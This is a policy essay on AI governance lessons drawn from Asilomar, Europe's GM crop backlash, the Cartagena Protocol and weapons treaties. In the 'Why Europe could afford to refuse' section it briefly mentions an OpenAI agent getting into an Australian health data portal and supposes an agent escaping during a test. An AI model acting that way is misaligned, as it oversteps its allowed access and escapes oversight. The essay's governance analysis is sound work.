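*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI, begins in 1972, when Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses, one of which could cause tumours in animals. Berg had planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped this step because he feared the altered bacteria might spread to people (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). In 1973 two other Californian scientists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, found an easier way to move genes between species, and many laboratories could soon do similar experiments.

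In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but biologists seem to have complied.

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced this pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments. Riskier experiments needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar guidelines a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. NIH began to relax the guidelines a few years later, as evidence of safety accumulated.

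According to Quartz, Berg later wrote that researchers had worked with such DNA ever since without any major reported incident. This doesn't settle whether the pause was necessary. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had wanted to go ahead at full speed, while David Baltimore had argued for restraint. Slides on the NIH website raise the possibility that Watson was right after all, and attribute the safety record to university oversight, responsible researchers and natural selection, which tends to eliminate altered bacteria in the wild. If natural selection was the main reason, the precautions mattered little. But the strictest of them held up only a small group of experiments for a few years, so even a modest chance of disaster would have justified them.

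### How GM food lost Europe

Chinese farmers planted the first commercial GM crop, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992. China withdrew it a few years later because cigarette companies feared that smokers would refuse it. In 1994 the Californian company Calgene began selling the Flavr Savr, a tomato that softened slowly. Brochures in the shops explained how Calgene had made it, and the packaging gave a telephone number for questions. Shoppers bought it, but Calgene had less expertise in fruit than in genetics. It packed some lorries so badly that workers had to empty them with shovels, and the tomato never made a profit.

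Large-scale planting of GM crops began in 1996 with soybeans, maize and cotton. According to Mohorčich, the area planted worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares that year to 39.9 million in 1999. The new crops saved farmers money or work but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste.

In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people who ate infected beef. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, so the announcement discredited the officials who were vouching for GM food, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Later that year American soybeans arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so most shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM soy. Early in 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, which added to general unease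 about biotechnology.

Surveys show that opposition to GM food rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to just over half in Britain. In the Netherlands it rose by only three points, to 25%. Campaigners from Greenpeace and other groups took advantage of the change by protesting in costume, occupying company offices and pulling up trial crops, and newspapers printed "Frankenfood" headlines.

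The campaigners' most effective target was the supermarkets. In 1998 the British chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and within about a year nearly every large European chain had followed. The chains could replace GM soy with ordinary soy at little cost, and none wanted to be the last. Food manufacturers then had to find other suppliers, and farmers who sold to those manufacturers had less reason to grow GM crops.

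National governments were meanwhile banning GM crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. New approvals needed a large majority of votes among member states. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block them, announced that they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. People call this halt a de facto moratorium because no law declared it.

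### The trade ruling and the right to refuse

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were losing sales, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members may restrict food and plants to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a scientific assessment of the risk. They may act before the evidence is complete only if the restriction is provisional and they look for more evidence.

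A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products had caused undue delay. It also found that six member states had banned particular GM products without an adequate risk assessment, after the EU's own scientists had judged the products safe. The panel did not decide whether GM food in general was safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale.

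The EU had already begun approving GM products again, mostly for import as animal feed, but planting hardly recovered. Mohorčich reports that the EU approved only one more crop for farmers to grow, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. Its maker soon withdrew it, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. The complaining countries had won their trade case, but the ruling could not create European demand for GM products.

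In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the planting of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Governments that wanted a ban no longer had to claim a danger they could not demonstrate. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used this right within months. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (Quemada, 2022) found that only one GM crop was still grown in the EU, an insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal.

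### New rules for gene editing

Newer techniques can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on GM organisms, written in 2001, covered these gene-edited plants too. The EU replaced that arrangement with a new regulation on 17 June 2026. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that it divides gene-edited plants into two categories:

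- **Category 1** plants have changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants.
- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label.

Plants with genes from unrelated species, which include most GM crops now on the market, stay under the old law. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that, at the European Parliament's insistence, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1. Seed bags will identify category 1 plants, but food made from them needs no label. Member states can still ban planting category 2 crops.

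Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades. According to European Commission guidance, it will apply only from July 2028, ten years after the court ruling that prompted it. A law's technical definitions can therefore stay in force for many years after the technology they were written for is out of date. AI rules that specify a fixed amount of FLOP face the same danger.

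Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) supports the reform but argues that regulators should judge every plant by its traits, regardless of how breeders produced it. It reports that the US Department of Agriculture is considering a similar break with its rules from the 1980s.

### How the Cartagena Protocol works

The EU could refuse GM crops because it had expert agencies and a market that exporters wanted. Many poorer countries had neither, so they asked for an international right to be told about GM imports and to turn them away. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an agreement under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, gives them that right. It dates from 2000 and entered into force in 2003, according to a University of Saskatchewan glossary. It covers "living modified organisms", such as seeds and whole grains, but not flour or oil, which cannot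 grow.

The strictest procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies the first time an exporter sends a particular GM organism to a country for release into the environment, as with seed for planting:

1. The exporter, or its government, notifies the importing country in writing and describes the organism, its new traits and its intended use.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and says which rules it will follow, its own or the protocol's.
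3. Experts assess the risk to wild plants and animals, taking human health into account. They must work case by case and use sound scientific methods. The importing country can make the exporter do the assessment or pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, the importing country approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Silence does not count as consent.
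5. The country publishes its decision in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange that all governments can consult. It can change the decision later if new evidence appears.

Grain for food, animal feed or processing makes up most of the trade and faces lighter rules. A country that approves a GM crop for these uses must tell the others through the Biosafety Clearing-House within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own law. Governments also publish their rules there. The EU's new law on gene editing, for example, appears in an August record titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (Biosafety Clearing-House, 2026).

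The protocol's most disputed clause applies the precautionary principle. An importing country may refuse an organism even if scientists know too little to be certain how much harm it could do. The clause sets no time limit and does not require the country to seek more evidence, so it gives countries more freedom than the WTO's rules do. Negotiators did not resolve this conflict. The preamble says that the protocol does not change countries' rights under other agreements, but also that it is not subordinate to those agreements.

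More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, including the EU, China, India and Brazil. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. The United States cannot join because it has never ratified the parent convention. In the WTO case, the EU asked the panel to take the protocol into account, but the panel declined because the three complaining countries were not parties. Exporters in those countries still have to obey the laws of any country they sell to, so the protocol affects them indirectly.

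### Where the crops grew

Quemada reports that 26 countries grew 192 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, nearly five times the area of 1999. Five countries had nine-tenths of it, according to figures from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology:

| Country | GM crops in 2018 (million hectares) | Share of world total | Party to the Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.0 | 39% | No |
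| Brazil | 51.3 | 27% | Yes |
| Argentina | 23.9 | 12% | No |
| Canada | 12.7 | 7% | No |
| India | 11.6 | 6% | Yes |
| Spain and Portugal | About 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Yes |

Brazil and India legalised GM crops partly because they could not stop farmers from growing them. Brazilian courts blocked GM soybeans in the late 1990s, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina and saved part of each harvest to plant again. By the time Brazil legalised the crop, they were growing millions of hectares of it. In 2001 Indian officials found thousands of hectares of unapproved GM cotton in Gujarat. They ordered farmers to destroy it, without much success, and approved GM cotton the following year. Once growers can copy a technology themselves, a government may have to legalise what it can no longer stop. Published AI models present the same difficulty because their users can copy them too.

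### What the crops did

The best-known meta-analysis, by the German economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim in 2014, combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and reduced the quantity of pesticide used by 37%. Of the two main kinds, insect-resistant crops, which produce their own insecticide, yielded about 25% more and needed about 42% less pesticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive a weedkiller that farmers spray over the whole field, yielded about 9% more but did not reduce pesticide use. Gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control insects.

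Farmers who adopt GM seed early may be better farmers anyway, which would exaggerate the seed's apparent effect. To account for this, Qaim and Jonas Kathage followed more than 500 cotton-growing households in India from 2002 to 2008 and compared each household's results over time. GM cotton still raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%.

These gains may not last. In India the pink bollworm, an important pest, evolved resistance to the insecticide in GM cotton. A 2020 study by Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone found that Indian cotton farmers were spending more on pesticides than before GM cotton arrived. By contrast, Quemada notes that American farmers eradicated the same pest by combining GM cotton with older methods, including the release of sterile moths.

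The evidence on total production is weaker than the farm studies suggest. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no change in how fast American maize, soybean and cotton yields were rising after GM varieties spread. Breeders had been raising yields for decades by other means. Many farmers chose herbicide-tolerant crops because weeding took less time, a benefit that yield figures don't measure.

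The evidence on food safety is much clearer. According to Quemada, bodies including the National Academies, the World Health Organization and Britain's Royal Society agree that food from approved GM crops is safe. The clearest damage has been on farms. *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how heavy use of the weedkillers that GM crops were designed to tolerate produced weeds that survive them, some of which are very hard to remove. It also describes a GM grass for golf courses that escaped from field trials in Oregon, clogged irrigation ditches and cost its maker millions of dollars to clear. Ordinary farming also breeds resistant weeds, but regulators could have paid more attention to these problems.

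### The effects in Africa

European attitudes had serious effects in Africa. In 2002, during a drought, Zambia refused American food aid because it contained GM maize, although almost three million Zambians needed food. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize poison. The government also worried that farmers would plant some of the grain and that Europe would then reject Zambian exports. Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize after it had been milled into flour, which nobody can plant. The World Food Programme took the GM maize out of Zambia and found other supplies, and the mass starvation many had predicted did not happen.

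The fear of losing European customers was greater than the facts justified. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has pointed out that African countries sold Europe very little of the crops that had GM varieties. But governments with few experts of their own had reason to take Europe's caution as a sign of danger. According to Mohorčich, news coverage spread the idea around the world that scientists had not yet settled the question.

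Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012, two months after a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The team had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age, and the journal retracted the paper a year later. Kenya kept the ban until October 2022, when President William Ruto's government lifted it during the worst drought in four decades. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal stopped imports and planting again while it considered the case.

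A 2017 study by the economist Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated that insect-resistant maize could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives in Kenya if farmers had been able to plant it from 2006. The range is wide because the estimate depends on many assumptions about how larger harvests save lives. African farmers also had their own reasons to reject GM crops. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton in 2008 and gave it up in 2016 because the fibres were shorter and sold for less.

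### Did precaution forfeit the benefits?

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, a Stanford essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", describes genetic modification and AI in the same terms, as technologies whose products most scientists consider safe, but which some commentators warn could cause planet-wide catastrophe and which science fiction has long used in stories about human arrogance. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for innovation, blames precaution for the "general collapse" of crop biotechnology in Europe. Companies could hardly get permission for field trials, academic laboratories abandoned the subject, and the industry moved to the Americas. Europe then became the world's largest importer of GM commodities. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise argues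 that speculative dangers do not justify restricting AI.

There is good evidence that Europe gave up economic and environmental benefits. Quemada cites an estimate that Spanish and Portuguese farmers earned an extra €285 million over 21 years from 1.65 million hectares of GM maize, or about €173 per hectare. He also cites an estimate that GM crops could have cut Europe's greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of the emissions from EU agriculture.

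But supermarkets shared the responsibility with regulators. They had removed GM ingredients before the five governments announced their blockade, so quicker approvals would have produced crops that few shops wanted. The losses to Europeans were modest, because they could buy ordinary food at almost the same price and feed their animals on imported GM soy. The people who lost most were probably in poorer countries, and they had no vote on European policy.

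Americans ate GM food for two decades while Europeans waited, and most of what scientists now know about its effects comes from countries that went ahead. Europe could therefore learn about the food's safety while it waited, which also makes its precautions look more foolish in retrospect than they were in 1999. A single country that delays AI could learn from others in the same way, but a worldwide pause would need its own programme of safety research because no country would be going ahead. The favourable record of GM food also provides very little evidence about AI, because it concerns particular plants. Regulators can test a maize variety for known toxins and allergens, but AI developers have no comparable test that rules out dangerous behaviour.

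### Can protest stop a profitable technology?

Campaigners for a pause in AI can find encouragement in the same events. Sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and the companies behind it were rich and well connected. Their European opponents could get on television with a few dozen people in costume and never needed enormous marches. Public opinion changed within three years, although the crops had caused no disaster. In 1998 Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign, but opposition kept growing.

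The protesters had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Green parties were in government in several countries, five member states could block the whole EU, and supermarkets could give in at almost no cost. AI companies sell directly to hundreds of millions of users, many of whom would miss the product, and campaigners have no retailer to embarrass into dropping it. The protests also halted GM crops only in Europe. The area planted with them worldwide doubled during the moratorium, from 1999 to 2004.

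Data centres may be a better target for opponents than AI models. Platformer reports a Gallup survey of May 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power station. Data Center Watch found that opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. The number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI executives and Republican politicians say in private that they cannot find a message to change people's minds quickly enough.

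This opposition could matter more than the European protests did, because it is strongest in the country that has most of the world's AI compute. Local planning boards can also refuse a project, much as the five European governments refused a crop. But most residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and giant buildings. A company can answer those complaints by paying for its own power station or building in a more welcoming district, and neither makes the AI any safer. The $130 billion figure also includes projects that were only delayed and may still go ahead. So far, the evidence shows that protest can make computing more expensive and slow its expansion, but not that it can bring about a pause.

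### Did secrecy cause the backlash?

A third explanation is that companies and regulators shut the public out. Mohorčich concludes that GM companies damaged their own product by appearing secretive and aggressive. They saw their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so the backlash surprised them. In 1996 a woman in north London told researchers, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." The most open companies did better, at least for a while. Calgene's tomato was one example, and another was a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that British supermarkets sold from 1996 for less than the ordinary kind. The purée was popular until the general retreat from GM food.

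An article in Issues in Science and Technology accuses American developers of repeating the mistake with gene-edited crops. It cites new names such as "precision breeding", which it considers misleading, and private letters in which companies asked the Department of Agriculture to confirm that its rules did not apply to their plants. The department agreed several times without public discussion. The article also reports that companies and regulators resisted labels on GM food for twenty years, although more than 90% of American consumers wanted them.

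The American case is also the main problem for this explanation. American shoppers got less information than Europeans and had no more say, yet support for GM food was 73% in 1995 and opposition rose only slightly over the next five years. Secrecy alone therefore did not cause the backlash. Europeans had just been through the BSE crisis, which gave them reason to distrust assurances about food.

More openness might not have won public acceptance for GM food either. George Gaskell, a social scientist whose work Mohorčich discusses, found that opposition grew where there was more press coverage, even when it was not especially negative. His data cannot show which came first in every country, since public worry also leads to more articles. But people accepted insulin from GM bacteria with little protest, which suggests that they tolerate an unfamiliar technology when they can see what they gain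 from it. On this evidence, AI companies start in a stronger position than seed companies did.

Trust is also a poor measure of safety. GM food lost public acceptance even though it was safe to eat, and a company that consults the public and labels its products may win acceptance for something dangerous. Public involvement is more useful when it gives somebody outside the industry the power to refuse. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes Australia's gene technology regulator as a model for AI for this reason. Researchers and companies there must by law get this independent official's permission for riskier work with GM organisms, whereas the AI proposal that IDM criticises would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk.

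### Why Europe could afford to refuse

Europe lost some farm income and part of an industry by refusing GM crops, but this did not weaken its defences, and no European government thought it would. In terms of the two-state example, the harm of being left behind (B) was small, so Europe could refuse the crops whatever other countries did. American and Chinese leaders think that B is very large for AI. A protest movement or a cautious regulator in either country would have to overcome that belief, an obstacle that European campaigners against GM food did not face.

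Europe could also achieve most of its aim, keeping GM crops out of its own fields and shops, without anyone else's agreement. What farmers grew in Iowa made little difference. A country that declines to build advanced AI is not protected in this way from AI built elsewhere, as Australia found when an OpenAI agent got into its health data portal. The Cartagena Protocol gives a country the right to refuse a shipment of seed but no control over what its neighbours plant. A similar agreement on AI would let Kenya turn away an American AI service, but it would not protect Kenya from an agent that escapes during a test in California.

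## Do international agreements on new technologies work?

Governments have signed treaties on many technologies besides nuclear weapons and modified crops, with results ranging from excellent to almost useless. Production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer has nearly ended, but the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. To explain these differences, researchers have analysed statistics on many treaties and studied a few closely.

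### The statistical evidence

There are more than 250,000 international treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) were the first to pool the evidence on whether they work, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be combined in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

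Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction, and some seemed to do harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the research team, highlights the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Countries that joined it had more child labour, no better health and worse human rights practices.

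Outside trade and finance, penalties for breaking a treaty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that treaties among fewer than about five countries seem to do better than very large ones. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from when it gained legal force, so they suspect that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave.

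These findings are weaker than they appear. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child health, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 10%, with standard errors of 4 and 10 percentage points. Their Z-statistics are 2.5 and 1, so only the first result is significant at the usual level, even though the estimated effect is the same. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the disappointing treaties may only be "insufficiently studied".

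Deciding what counts as an effect is also hard. Part of the evidence against the children's convention is that its members had lower ratings based on Amnesty International's reports. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that such ratings become harsher over time, because monitors find more abuses and apply stricter standards. After correcting for this, he found that countries that had ratified the UN torture convention treated people better, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the meta-analysis, also mentions contradictory studies of the torture convention.

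A researcher must also estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Every UN member except the United States has joined the children's convention, so there are almost no non-members to compare with. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* dealt with a similar problem by projecting the earlier trend in smoking beyond 2003, when governments adopted the tobacco convention. World consumption fell no faster after 2003 than before. It was lower than projected in rich countries and higher than projected in poorer ones, so an average difference of zero can hide large differences in opposite directions. But a projection cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other changes around 2003.

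Governments choose which treaties to join, which also distorts the results. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, such a treaty may attract repressive governments without making any government more repressive. A treaty may also appear to improve policy when governments sign it because they have already decided to change.

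Selection could even explain the finding on penalties. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. If governments accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, penalties will look effective even if they change nothing. But the three also concluded that treaties demanding real sacrifices need penalties, so there is a good theoretical reason to believe that penalties work, although the statistics cannot prove it.

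The review also leaves out weapons treaties such as SALT I, the INF Treaty and START, because it included only treaties among more than two countries. Its results are a reason not to expect much from a typical treaty, but they don't help much in designing one for a particular technology.

### Four agreements

The four agreements below all deal with a dangerous technology, but they differ greatly in what they required of governments and how anyone could check compliance.

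| Agreement | What it restricts | Who checks | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | Low for most states, which had no such weapons | The Soviet Union broke it secretly for almost two decades |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and using chemicals that destroy ozone | Governments report, and scientists measure the air | Modest, thanks to substitutes | Production has nearly ended |
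| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | International inspectors | High for the United States and Russia, which had most of the weapons | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Nobody | Very low | No army has used them widely |

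### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Countries with chemical weapons had to declare and destroy them, with inspectors from the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watching. They declared about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline, in a programme that cost about $40 billion. The treaty does not account for all of this destruction, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of the American stock.

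Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody produces new weapons, which many civilian factories could do. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The convention divides such chemicals into three lists according to their danger and their ordinary uses, and plants that handle more than certain amounts must report to the OPCW and admit inspectors. During the most intrusive inspections, the host can protect trade secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers and limiting chemical analysis to a test for listed substances. Chemical companies helped negotiators work out these rules. They had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because members may not sell some of the listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

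Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. Yet no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government would be embarrassed if the inspection it demanded found nothing.

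Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some weapons and went on using them. Investigators established this, but Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria, and the OPCW, which oversees the convention, could do little more than suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021. A Syrian government offered to open the remaining sites only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW then suspected there were more than 100, far more than Assad had declared.

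*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of attempts to restrain weapons since ancient times, argues that armies at war fear retaliation more than law. Assad used gas on people who could not retaliate in kind. Germany murdered people with gas during the Second World War but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with it. On this view, the chemical weapons convention was weakest where a government attacked its own population.

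### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and has 187 parties, but it has no inspectors. Since 1987, members have promised to send each other annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The unit that handles these reports has a staff of three, according to Wasil and colleagues. A state can take a suspected violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against itself.

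The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that administered the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 it also ran Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

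Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of verification, which is probably only part of the explanation. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Biopreparat began before the treaty took effect, so Soviet leaders may never have intended to comply. Inspectors might also have missed Biopreparat, as they missed Iraq's secret uranium programme. Still, Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. If Soviet leaders believed the same, inspections of American laboratories could have removed one of their reasons for continuing.

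Governments discussed a system of inspections through the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials complained that a country could still hide weapons work in laboratories it did not have to declare, and they feared that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. Both objections were reasonable, but closer inspections would have eased the first concern and worsened the second. Weapons work can fit into a small part of an ordinary laboratory, so inspectors would have to see a great deal of legitimate research to rule it out.

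### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

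*Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article critical of most environmental treaties, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2022, a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than most. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that restricting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. This matches the case in the two-state example where a state gains from restraint even without a treaty. Substitutes kept the cost down, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 because it hoped to sell the replacements.

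Other countries had less to gain and might have left the work to the Americans. The protocol therefore banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and later restricted trade in products that contained them. As more countries joined, those outside lost more trade. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions made each country want to join as long as enough others did. In effect, they turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game.

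The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in the early 1990s has spent billions of dollars on their additional costs. China and India joined the protocol only after richer countries had agreed to the fund.

The protocol is also unusually easy to update. With a two-thirds majority, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its lists, and the change binds all members without further ratification. Members used this power to turn the original halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out. They still need a full amendment to add a chemical, as they did in 2016 for HFCs, substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases.

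Cheating has been hard to hide because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can detect them without access to the factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

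### Blinding lasers

By the mid-1990s a laser could permanently blind a soldier at a distance, and a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale. Governments banned the use and transfer of these lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked remarkably well, although nobody verifies compliance.

A rule that protects soldiers' eyes can seem odd when the laws of war let armies kill those same soldiers. The ban has lasted anyway, partly because it restricts armies so little. They can still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy only temporarily, to achieve much the same result on the battlefield. The ban also defines the forbidden weapon by its purpose, so manufacturers cannot escape it by changing the power or colour of the beam.

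A ban that defines a weapon by its technical details may not cover other ways of causing the same harm. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters on the ground, which the text did not mention. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new weapon should focus on the weapon's purpose, since nobody can predict its technical details. Such a rule lasts longer, but cheating can be harder to prove. For example, a powerful laser dazzler may permanently damage eyesight at close range, and an inspector cannot tell from the device whether its designer intended that.

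It is unclear how much the protocol on blinding lasers has achieved, because armies have other ways to disable an enemy and might have shown little interest in these weapons anyway. The ban is good evidence that governments can agree before a weapon spreads, but weak evidence that they would do so for a weapon they expected to win wars. Scharre and Lamberth argue more generally that states find it easier to give up a new weapon before their armies depend on it, but are reluctant to do so while its value is unknown.

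### When rivals agree

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control has succeeded or failed depending on how desirable and how feasible it was. An agreement is desirable if a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war. An agreement is more feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, others can see that they do, and few states need to take part.

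A weapon's military value usually matters most to whether an agreement on it works. Nuclear weapons are more terrible than gas, but they are decisive, so the countries that have them keep them. Chemical weapons have some use, since even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and sight, but most states consider this advantage too small to justify the suffering and the likely reprisals.

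In wartime, simple bans last better than complicated rules. In the early twentieth century, governments allowed submarines and bombers but tried to restrict which targets they could attack, and the restrictions collapsed in war. The Soviet–American nuclear treaties had very complicated rules, but they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985, restrict exports that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons.

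A weakness of this theory is that military value is judged after the event, when a weapon that states gave up can easily seem never to have been very valuable. Feasibility is easier to test, and political scientists have studied one part of it, verification, in more detail.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states fail to make arms control deals because inspectors may learn too much. When two states both arm, they usually end up poorer with much the same balance of power as before, so both should prefer a deal. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to make one, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

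Their model has one state that may arm secretly and another that watches it. The chance that one round of secret arming succeeds is λ, and the chance that the watching state detects an unsuccessful round is τ. Arming costs k, success would bring the cheat a gain of W, and S is everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. If one ignores the model's discount on future gains, the first state will keep a deal only if

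(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance that a cheat loses it. The right side is the cheat's expected gain. With invented values of λ = 20%, W = 40, k = 2 and S = 10, the expected gain is 6, so the chance of detection must be at least 50%. If spies and satellites provide only a 30% chance of detection, there can be no deal without inspectors.

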